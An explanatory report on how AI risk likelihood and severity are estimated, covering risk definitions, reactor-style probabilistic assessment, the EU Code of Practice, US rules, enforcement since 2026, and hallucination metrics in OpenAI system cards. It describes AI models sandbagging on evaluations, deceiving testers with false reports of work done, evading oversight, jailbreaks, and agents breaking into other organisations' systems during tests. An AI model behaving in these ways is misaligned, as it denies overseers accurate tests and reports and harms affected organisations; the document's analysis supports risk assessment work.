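# Estimating the likelihood and severity of AI risks: how jailbreaks, hallucination, deception, bias and sandbagging enter the assessment

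## What a risk estimate is and what model tests contribute to it

AI risk estimation means judging how likely an AI model is to cause a particular harm and how bad that harm would be. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, do this before they release a model and should continue afterwards. They use their own tests, tests by outsiders, expert opinion and a fairly short record of past incidents. The tests measure things like the share of answers that were false, the share of attacks that got past a filter, or the score on a set of hacking exercises. Turning these results into a risk estimate takes several more steps, most of which require judgement.

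Official US and EU definitions of risk are nearly the same. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the European Commission reproduces on its *Article 3* page, defines it as the probability that harm occurs, combined with the harm's severity. "Magnitude" and "severity" both mean the size of the harm if it occurs. The only real difference is that NIST counts good consequences as well as bad ones, though it narrows the term to harm when discussing negative impacts.

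Neither definition settles how to combine the two parts. The obvious way is to multiply them, and the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* page gives the product of likelihood and consequences as the traditional definition. (The NRC is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the method it uses for reactors.) Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called the product misleading, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred a list. For each scenario an analyst asks what can happen (s), how likely it is (p) and what the damage would be (x), and the risk is the entire set of answers:

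R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The analyst can then sort the scenarios by damage and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting curve shows the chance of at least a given amount of damage. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk and its average as only one property of it.

### From a failure rate to a harm

The product is still a useful place to start, so long as nobody mistakes it for the whole answer. For ordinary failures it has four factors:

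expected harm = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to harm × severity

Exposure is the number of times a situation arises in which the failure could occur. The failure rate is the share of those times in which it does.

Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million questions about medicines in a month (all numbers in this example are invented). One answer in 1,000 gives a wrong dose, which makes 10,000 wrong answers. Most people notice the error, ask a pharmacist or never take the medicine, but one wrong answer in 500 makes somebody ill, so 20 people fall ill. If each case costs €5,000 in treatment and lost work, the expected harm is €100,000 a month.

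The developer can count the questions from its own logs and measure the error rate with a set of test questions. Health economists could supply a figure for the cost. No test of the model measures the one-in-500 figure, because it depends on patients, pharmacists and packaging. If the true figure is one in 50, then 200 people fall ill and the harm is €1 million, but the model's test scores are the same.

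A second invented risk is a one-in-10,000 chance each month of a disaster that costs €1 billion. Its expected harm is also €100,000 a month. Paté-Cornell (2025) writes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that the average is useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for anyone who gives extra weight to the extremes. Most people responsible for public safety presumably give the extremes that extra weight.

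Misuse needs a different chain, because someone has to decide to do harm. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose three linked probabilities:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The upright bar means "given that". Each probability after the first is conditional on the step before it, so an analyst can't estimate the steps separately and multiply the results. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three figures could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

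### What the tests measure

A developer's own staff run internal tests, often on early versions of a model that nobody else sees. People who don't depend on the developer run outside tests. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models, rules out financial, operational and management ties between these testers and the developer.

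A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. It is easy to repeat and useful for comparing models, but it covers only what its makers included. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model or its safeguards fail, as an attacker would. They can report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtained the forbidden help, and they may also find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to list. A human uplift study gives the same task to people with and without the model and compares their performance. Post-release monitoring collects user feedback, incident reports and usage records.

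Of the four factors, benchmarks and red-teaming mostly provide failure rates. Monitoring provides data on exposure and may capture some of the harm. An uplift study comes closer to measuring harm than a benchmark does because it measures what people achieve with the model, although its participants are volunteers on a practice task. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the process under the European code as a loop in which the scenarios should shape the choice of tests and monitoring results should feed back into the analysis.

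A test result applies to real use only as far as the test resembles real use. Paté-Cornell gives the example of engineers testing model buildings on shaking tables, where the data are useful if the model building is realistic and the table reproduces the waves of a real earthquake. NIST also warns that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, and that a developer often won't know how customers will use its system. Another weakness of AI tests is that scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out a model's full ability. If testers put in little effort, the score will be low even if the model can do better.

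Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, reviewed public attempts at risk assessment and found that they largely stop at measuring capabilities, meaning what a model can do at its best. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its output, because the score leaves out who would attack, what they would attack and how the harm would follow. This seems right, and the invented chatbot's error rate has the same gap because it includes no information about patients.

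### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In this field, "probability" can mean a frequency, such as three false answers per thousand, or a degree of belief, such as a 1% chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe in the next year. Nobody can measure the second kind by counting outcomes over many trials, because the year can't be repeated.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that both usages were sound and that the trouble came from giving them one name. They connected the two with a lottery, using frequency to measure belief. In their example, someone is about to draw one coupon blindfolded from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They assigned the value 0.632 to the confidence that person should have of drawing number 632 or lower. Someone who gives a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow is claiming the same confidence, even though the race takes place only once.

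A benchmark measures how often a model behaves in a given way on the questions it contains. Red-teaming measures how often a particular group of attackers succeeds in the time they are given, and an uplift study compares how often people succeed at a task with and without the model. Monitoring measures how often a behavior occurs in real use, but only after the fact. No test yields the probability of a one-off catastrophe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, lets people use test results to revise an estimate they already have.

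Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can carry out some dangerous task. A model that can't do the task always fails the test. A model that can do it fails one time in ten, because the testers don't manage to draw the ability out. Of 100 new models like this one, 20 would be capable and 2 of those would fail, as would all 80 of the others. Only 2 of the 82 failures would come from capable models, so after a failed test the analyst's estimate should drop from 20% to about 2.4%. The test result lowers the estimate a lot, but the 20% was the analyst's own judgment, and the one-in-ten rate very likely was too.

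People disagree about how much such figures are worth. Kaplan and Garrick rejected the complaint that there are too few data to use probability, arguing that when data are scarce, there is nothing else one can use. Paté-Cornell also relies on degrees of belief for events that have never happened, but she is more wary of the experts who supply them. She notes that experts can be biased towards the decision they want, and that some are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. She would consult each expert only on the parts of the problem where they have real experience, which leaves some parts without an expert when the type of system is only a few years old.

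### Five ways for a model to go wrong

Five failure modes (recognisable ways in which a model or its safeguards go wrong) come up repeatedly in developers' assessments. The examples in the table are made up.

| Failure mode | What it is | Everyday example | Role in the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | A false statement that a model presents as fact | A travel assistant quotes a refund rule that the airline doesn't have | A harm in itself |
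| Bias | Systematically different treatment of people or viewpoints without a justifying reason | A hiring tool gives two identical CVs different scores because of the names on them | A harm in itself |
| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets help that the developer trained the model to refuse | A user rewords a request that the model has just refused, and gets the answer | Raises the chance of misuse |
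| Sandbagging | Deliberate underperformance on a test | A model that solves a chemistry problem in ordinary use deliberately gets it wrong in a test | A reason to distrust the tests |
| Deception | Behaviour that leads people to a false belief although the model holds information to the contrary | A coding assistant reports that its program passed every check, when its own log shows that it ran none | A harm in itself and a reason to distrust the tests |

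Hallucination and bias fit the four-factor chain directly. Testers measure how often they occur, and the remaining factors cover exposure and consequences. Severity is harder to estimate for bias than for a wrong dose, because the harm may be a job that someone never hears about. A single decision also rarely reveals bias, so testers have to compare many pairs of CVs to find a pattern.

A jailbreak does little harm by itself. Someone who uses one to extract information found in any library has not gained much. Jailbreaks affect the middle term of the misuse chain, the chance that someone misuses a capability given that it exists, so their weight in the risk estimate depends on how dangerous the capability is. An attack success rate that matters little for one model can be the main finding for a model with more dangerous capabilities.

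Sandbagging changes what testers believe about the risk factors, not the factors themselves. The calculation with 100 models assumed that a capable model fails only one time in ten. If capable models fail on purpose more often than that, a failed test is weaker evidence of safety, and in the extreme case it is no evidence.

Deception enters a risk estimate both as a harm and as a source of measurement error. If the coding assistant gives its false report to a customer, the customer may ship broken software, which is an ordinary harm with a frequency and a severity. If it gives the same report to a tester, the tester records a wrong number. Unlike a hallucination, the false report contradicts information in the assistant's log. This makes deception harder to measure, because a tester has to show both that the statement was false and that the model had information to the contrary. In the European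 code's glossary, the European Commission counts a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms as a case of deception, so that kind of sandbagging is deception under the code. Separate terms are still useful because sandbagging hides what a model can do, while deception may mislead people about anything.

### Words, grids and curves

Developers report the finished estimate in one of three formats, all of which the European code accepts.

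The simplest risk estimate is a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical". Such a word hides any number behind it, and two readers may take "moderate" to mean probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. More seriously, Paté-Cornell argues that verbal ratings often mix the facts with the wishes and fears of whoever chose the word. They also give no way to compare one risk with another or to allow for failures that tend to happen together. The invented chatbot and the invented disaster could both be rated "moderate", and readers couldn't tell from the word that the chatbot causes a small, steady number of illnesses while the disaster is unlikely but ruinous.

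A risk matrix puts probability on one axis and severity on the other, so it separates an "almost certain, low impact" risk from a "very unlikely, extreme impact" one. But it hides the differences between risks in the same cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance points out that neighbouring bands usually differ by a factor of ten, so the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. For example, in a cell covering a probability of 1% to 10% and damage of €1 million to €10 million, the expected loss ranges from €10,000 to €1 million. A developer could therefore cut a risk by 90% without moving it to a different cell.

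The third format is a probability distribution, such as a 50% chance of more than 20 illnesses in a month and a 5% chance of more than 100. It is the most informative of the three and probably the easiest to trust too much. Touzet and colleagues, who favour numbers, concede that numerical methods are not inherently more accurate than verbal ones, and that people give figures extra weight when they look precise. A distribution does not show the assumptions behind it. It also does not separate variation in outcomes from the analysts' uncertainty, since either can make the curve wide. To separate them, Kaplan and Garrick proposed drawing a family of curves instead of one, so that the gaps between the curves show how unsure the analysts are.

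### A method from reactors and rockets

Nearly all of these methods come from probabilistic risk assessment, which, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, rose to prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* explains how it works for a reactor. Analysts choose the outcome they want to prevent, usually damage to the core. They list the events that could start it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. They use event trees to trace what the plant could do next, and fault trees to work out which combinations of broken pumps and valves would disable a safety system. For each starting event, they add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage and multiply the total by how often that event occurs.

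A risk assessment of a nuclear reactor can stop at any of three levels. The first estimates how often the core is damaged, the second how much radioactive material escapes, and the third how much illness and economic loss follow. Uncertainty grows at each level because the later estimates depend on things like weather, which is harder to model than pumps. Most tests of AI models resemble the first level at best. They measure how often the model fails, but a risk estimate, by definition, must also cover the harm that results.

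The method had a bad start. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the agency's historian, officials in the early 1970s wanted to persuade the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and a three-year, $3 million project produced the figures in 1975. The fault trees were better than anything before them, but there was little data, and the summary presented very low probabilities with far more confidence than the calculations justified. An outside committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the agency disowned the summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later, in 1979. The 1975 study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident, so its list of scenarios held up much better than its probabilities.

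Even less data is available for AI models. Paté-Cornell recalls that engineers assessing the first nuclear power stations could borrow figures from the reactors in navy submarines. A model with a new capability has no comparable predecessor, and it has no parts with known failure rates. An engineer can break a power grid down into generators, lines and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues see no equivalent for a neural network, because training produces its behaviour as a whole.

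Unlike cooling pipes, attackers learn from failed attempts. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating each attempt as an independent and identical trial will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

AI risk is also hard to estimate because developers retrain and replace their models every few months. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the assessor's job to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs. Such rapid change weakens an approach developed for reactor studies. When critics of those studies asked about accidents nobody had thought of, Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" to the list and giving it a probability too. They noted that assessors always have one piece of evidence about that category, which is that nothing in it has happened yet. This evidence is useful for a reactor design with decades of operation behind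 it, but of little use for a model that has been in service for only a few months.

Wisakanto and colleagues respond by asking assessors to place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, measured in orders of magnitude, rather than estimate precise probabilities. The evidence can't support much more precision than that. But the bands may not show whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces, because two models can fall in the same bands even when one is several times riskier than the other.

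## The EU Code of Practice: which failure modes developers must count

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* hosts the official copy and lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Developers that don't sign must prove compliance another way.

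Nine independent experts wrote the safety and security chapter. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they gave OpenAI's o3, then one of the strongest models on sale, as an example of a model the chapter covers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a developer must complete, in order, before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and starts again. The five failure modes enter at different steps, and the step largely determines how much weight each one gets.

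### Finding the risks

Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Measure 2.1 of the chapter gives developers two ways to find such risks.

One is a list of four risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model helps people to cause attacks or accidents with such materials.
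- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The other is an open search, in which the developer draws up its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decides which are systemic. Appendix 1.1 gives examples, including risks to non-discrimination and risks from false content, so bias and hallucination can qualify as systemic risks in their own right.

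In practice, a developer can easily leave them out. For example, the hypothetical chatbot's wrong doses make 20 people ill each month. It gets ten million questions a month, so it has wide reach, and public health is on the list. But weaker models also invent doses, so the developer can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. Someone else could reply that people ask a model so many medical questions only because it is so capable. The chapter leaves the developer to decide whether the risk qualifies.

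The only place hallucination and bias are certain to appear is Appendix 1.3, which lists possible sources of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues sort these into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (the tools, access and setting it has). A tendency to hallucinate and "discriminatory bias" are both propensities. A source counts only to the extent that it contributes to a systemic risk, and for hallucination that link is often weak. For example, the chapter defines harmful manipulation as "strategic" distortion, which excludes accidental falsehoods. Hallucination could even lower a CBRN risk estimate, because a model that makes up steps is less useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

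The Code lists jailbreaks under affordances, as "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The same list includes the number of users and the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse the model. An analyst needs all of these to estimate the chance of misuse.

Deception appears more often than any of the other failure modes. The Code lists the ability to deceive as a capability and the tendency to deceive as a propensity, since a model that could mislead its users very well may rarely do so. Deception also features in the descriptions of two of the four compulsory risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sandbagging is not listed separately as a source of risk, but two abilities involved in it are, recognising an evaluation and evading human oversight.

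The developer then writes scenarios for each systemic risk. Measure 2.2 requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate". In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this lets the developer decide how long the list of things that can happen should be.

### Gathering evidence

Measure 3.1 requires developers to look for information that doesn't come from the model. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and surveys of the people a model might affect. Developers would have to use these sources to estimate the chance that a failure leads to harm, because no model test can measure it. But the methods are only examples, and the search again has to be only as broad and deep as is appropriate.

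The rules on testing the model, in Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3, are much more specific. Results must be accurate within the test, reproducible by others and informative about behaviour outside the test. Developers can support this last requirement by documenting how the test setting differs from the real one. Under the chapter, 20 business days is an appropriate minimum for testing most risks. Testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

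Appendix 3.2 requires testers to elicit the model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people who would misuse it in the scenario at hand. If the scenario involves criminals who can retrain the model and connect it to hacking tools, testing it with plain questions is not enough. Testers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them during the test, for example by sandbagging.

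Appendix 3.3 also requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, including by jailbreaking, with effort proportionate to how much the case for release depends on those safeguards. If a model could help with a weapon but normally refuses, that case depends entirely on the refusals.

In their report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises them, developers must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the model at its full ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious attack at 4% without safeguards and 0.2% with them, a reduction of 95%. If a jailbreak lets a fifth of would-be attackers through, the chance is closer to 0.8%, four times the reported figure, even though the model has not changed.

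Developers must also have outsiders test a model, unless it is no riskier than an earlier one with a completed assessment. They are also exempt if they searched early for qualified testers, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, they must treat the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty.

### The estimate and the decision

Measure 3.3 requires the developer to turn its scenarios into pathways from model to harm. Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, which is the step that matches the Act's definition of risk. Measure 3.4 is two short paragraphs long, and most of the second is about the format of the estimates.

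The decision in Measure 4.1 rests on capability tiers. Developers must define these tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, using capabilities such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above what the model can do now. Risk estimates "may" also form part of a tier. Developers must consider their estimates when they decide, but they can draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk without using a probability of harm. Samwald and colleagues presumably chose capabilities because developers can already measure them. As a result, the tiers need not cover hallucination and bias, which are tendencies rather than capabilities.

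A safety margin then has to cover what the assessment may have missed. The chapter names three sources of error:

- **The risk may grow:** the model may become more capable after the assessment.
- **The assessment may be wrong:** testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
- **The safeguards may fail:** people may get round them or switch them off, or the model may subvert them.

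Sandbagging belongs under the second heading and jailbreaks under the third.

A margin could change a release decision, as in this example, again with invented numbers. A developer sets the next cyber tier at 60% on a test, and the model scores 50%. Staff think better prompts might have added six points and tools due after release might add five more. The true figure could then be 61%, so the developer should treat the model as having reached the tier. Without a margin, it would have released the model as safely below the tier. The chapter doesn't specify how wide the margin should be, and a developer that assumed three points for prompts instead of six would have estimated 58% and released the model.

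If the risk is not acceptable, Measure 4.2 forbids the developer to proceed. The developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

### Is one word enough?

A developer can satisfy the format rule in Measure 3.4 by writing "moderate" next to cyber offence, because the chapter gives "moderate" as an example. Such words are vague, and no later event could show that "moderate" was wrong.

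The defence of describing the risk in words is that nobody has the data to say whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.3% or 3%, and a made-up figure might mislead readers more than a word would. The chapter also requires the developer to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable, explain its assumptions and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A careful report could do all of that in prose and be more useful than a bare percentage.

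This argument rightly warns against false precision, but it is weak support for using words alone. The chapter also accepts a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros, and a developer can make both ranges wide enough to reflect its uncertainty. An estimate of a 1–10% chance per year of €100 million to €1 billion in damage is vague, but a few years of heavy damage across several developers would still count against it.

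Other parts of the chapter are hard to carry out using only verbal ratings. The safety margin should reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments, but nobody can score the accuracy of "moderate". Developers must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, and there is no rule for combining a "moderate" with two "lows". Measure 1.1 already requires them to forecast when they will reach the next capability tier and explain their uncertainties. They may give the forecast as a time range or probability distribution. A company that can give a range for when a model will become dangerous can probably also give one for how much harm would follow.

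### After release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market. Suggested methods include rewarding people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. They must update their report if an incident or a new capability undermines the case for release, and usually every six months for their most capable models.

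Developers must report incidents far less severe than the risks the Code requires them to assess. After learning that their model was involved, they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. So if a model invents a dose that kills one patient, the developer must report the death within ten days, even though it did not have to estimate that risk beforehand. A discriminatory hiring decision could similarly fall under the 15-day rule. These reports should inform the next risk assessment, which is probably the most likely way for hallucination and bias to count for more under the Code.

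### How other rules draw the line

CSET suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape expectations outside Europe by serving as a minimum standard. American documents differ a good deal on which failure modes count.

NIST's voluntary framework of January 2023 is the broadest. Under its item MAP 5.1, organisations should document the likelihood and magnitude of every impact they identify, using expected use, past use in similar settings, incident reports and outside feedback. It sets no minimum severity, so 20 cases of illness a month would count. The *Generative AI Profile*, a companion document from July 2024, lists confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination) and harmful bias separately among its 12 risks of generative models. This may change in the current revision, because the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation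 and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but much narrower. It concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The chatbot's wrong doses would make 240 people ill in a year, but the law would not cover them because they are separate incidents and involve none of these behaviours. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

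The companies' own frameworks set even higher thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that killed 100 people and cost $2 billion would count as catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and the policy still covers catastrophic risks. The first version, from 2023, described these risks with nearly the same figures as OpenAI's.

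| Document | Hallucination and bias | Jailbreaks | Sandbagging | Deception by the model | Severity at which it begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code | Sources of risk, and possible risks in themselves | Source of risk, and part of safeguard tests | Threat to the tests | Source of risk and threat to the tests | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |
| NIST profile | Risks in themselves | A way of obtaining harmful content | No entry | No entry of its own | None |
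| SB 53 | Outside its scope | Only through the safeguards developers describe | Not named | Reportable incident | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| OpenAI framework | Outside its scope | Part of safeguard tests | A topic for research | Part of research on models undermining safeguards | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic policy | Outside its scope | Through the strength of safeguards | Part of misalignment risk | Part of misalignment risk | Catastrophe |

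The companies still test for hallucination and bias and publish the results, but they don't use those results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

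So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set dealt with security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

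In October the Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, from mid-October, reports no finding of an infringement and no penalty. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers a model still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that it applies once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The Code is clearer on this point, because its signatories, including both companies, accept that they should also assess risks during development.

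The Commission sent the two companies more questions on 6 November. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that they had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, incident reports will undercount failures, and any frequency calculated from them will be too low.

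The new questions also cover how the companies have changed their risk assessments since the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

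## Hallucination and bias: error rates multiplied by use

Hallucination and bias are the failures an ordinary user is most likely to run into. The EU Code lets developers leave both out of the formal risk estimate, but developers still publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's cards are a useful example because they describe the tests in some detail. They mostly contain failure rates, which are only one of the four factors in expected harm.

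### From an answer to an error rate

A chatbot's answer can be partly right, so a tester has to decide what counts as an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the fullest account of the company's method, including the instructions for the language models that grade the answers.

First, o3, an older OpenAI model, breaks an answer into self-contained factual claims. It skips fiction, repetition and anything that doesn't bear on the question. In OpenAI's example, a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama becomes six claims, including that he is an attorney. Other copies of o3 then take the claims in batches of ten, search the web up to three times for each one, and mark it true, false or unsure. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that contain an error.

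OpenAI used this procedure on public sets of prompts, such as requests for biographies. For prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, it used a similar grader that also separated major errors from minor ones. Human reviewers judged the same claims independently and agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the humans, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

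That may be right, but disagreement on one claim in four is high when most of the error rates are around one in ten or lower. Unless the reviewers saw a sample with unusually many errors, the disputed claims must have outnumbered the false ones. This casts more doubt on the absolute rates than on the comparisons between models, because the same grader probably makes similar mistakes about each model.

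### Per claim or per answer

Suppose a tester checks ten answers with ten claims each and finds ten false claims. The error rate per claim is 10%. If all the false claims are in one answer, 10% of answers contain an error, but if each answer has one, 100% do.

OpenAI published both rates for GPT-5 in August 2025, in a chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 thinking, the slower version, reasons before it answers and replaced o3. The faster version, GPT-5 main, replaced GPT-4o.

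| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

With 7.2 correct claims per answer, GPT-5 thinking makes about 7.5 claims in total. If each had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, the share of answers with at least one error would be

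1 − 0.955^7.5 ≈ 29%

The chart shows 4.8%. The gap arises partly because the per-answer rate counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in a few bad answers.

For a risk estimate, the error rate per answer is usually better than the rate per claim, since people ask questions and act on answers. Multiplying the number of questions by a rate per claim gives neither the number of false claims nor the number of bad answers.

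A model can lower its error rate per answer by making fewer claims. GPT-5 main gave 44% fewer answers with a major error than GPT-4o, but its answers also contained fewer correct claims. Its error rate per claim was only 26% lower, so shorter answers may explain some of the improvement.

A model can also decline to answer. OpenAI tested its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The small version of GPT-5 thinking got 22% right and 26% wrong, while its predecessor, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The two had similar accuracy, but the newer model apparently declined to answer about half the questions and the older one almost none. Users who need an answer may find the newer model less satisfying, though it gives only about a third as many wrong answers.

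### One model, several rates

GPT-5 thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% on SimpleQA without web access, while 4.5% of its claims were wrong on ordinary prompts with web access. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate therefore has to say which questions and tools it refers to.

Even tests with nearly the same description can give different results. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a grader with web access. According to the news site Aigazine, the new charts showed GPT-5 thinking making errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of answers. If those figures are right, the model's error rate per claim had fallen by three quarters in four months, while the share of its answers with a major error had risen by half. A change in the prompts, the grader or the settings is a more likely explanation than a change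 in the model.

OpenAI's descriptions of GPT-5.2 also show how much wording matters. In its announcement, OpenAI said that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1, and cautioned that the models grading the answers may make errors too. In the system card, it described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The two descriptions could both be fair, since by Aigazine's figures the share of answers with a major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a drop of about a third, or three percentage points.

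### What the latest cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports on three sets of prompts. The first resembles fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. The second consists of real conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the answers, and OpenAI plots the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one.

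GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two models in the card, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model, made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions and roughly 30% fewer on the others. OpenAI states that the rates don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary use, because it chose hard prompts, so the card doesn't give an everyday error rate for GPT-5.5 Instant or the newer models.

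The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports error rates for OpenAI's flagship model only on conversations that users had flagged. OpenAI measured whether the model made any error in its answer and whether it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates are expected to be much higher than in ordinary use.

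OpenAI gives a similar warning in the Astra card about its "production benchmarks", which test whether a model responds safely to requests on subjects such as violence or self-harm. "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic," it writes, a sentence it had already used in its GPT-5.2 card. OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it ran the tests without the filters used in the product.

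*GPT-5.6* (2026), the PDF version of OpenAI's August card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 0.765 on gore, so 23.5% of its responses in that category broke OpenAI's rules. This does not mean that almost a quarter of ChatGPT's answers about gore break them, and readers should not multiply 23.5% by the number of such conversations in a day. Nor should they multiply Astra's hallucination rate on flagged conversations by ChatGPT's daily use.

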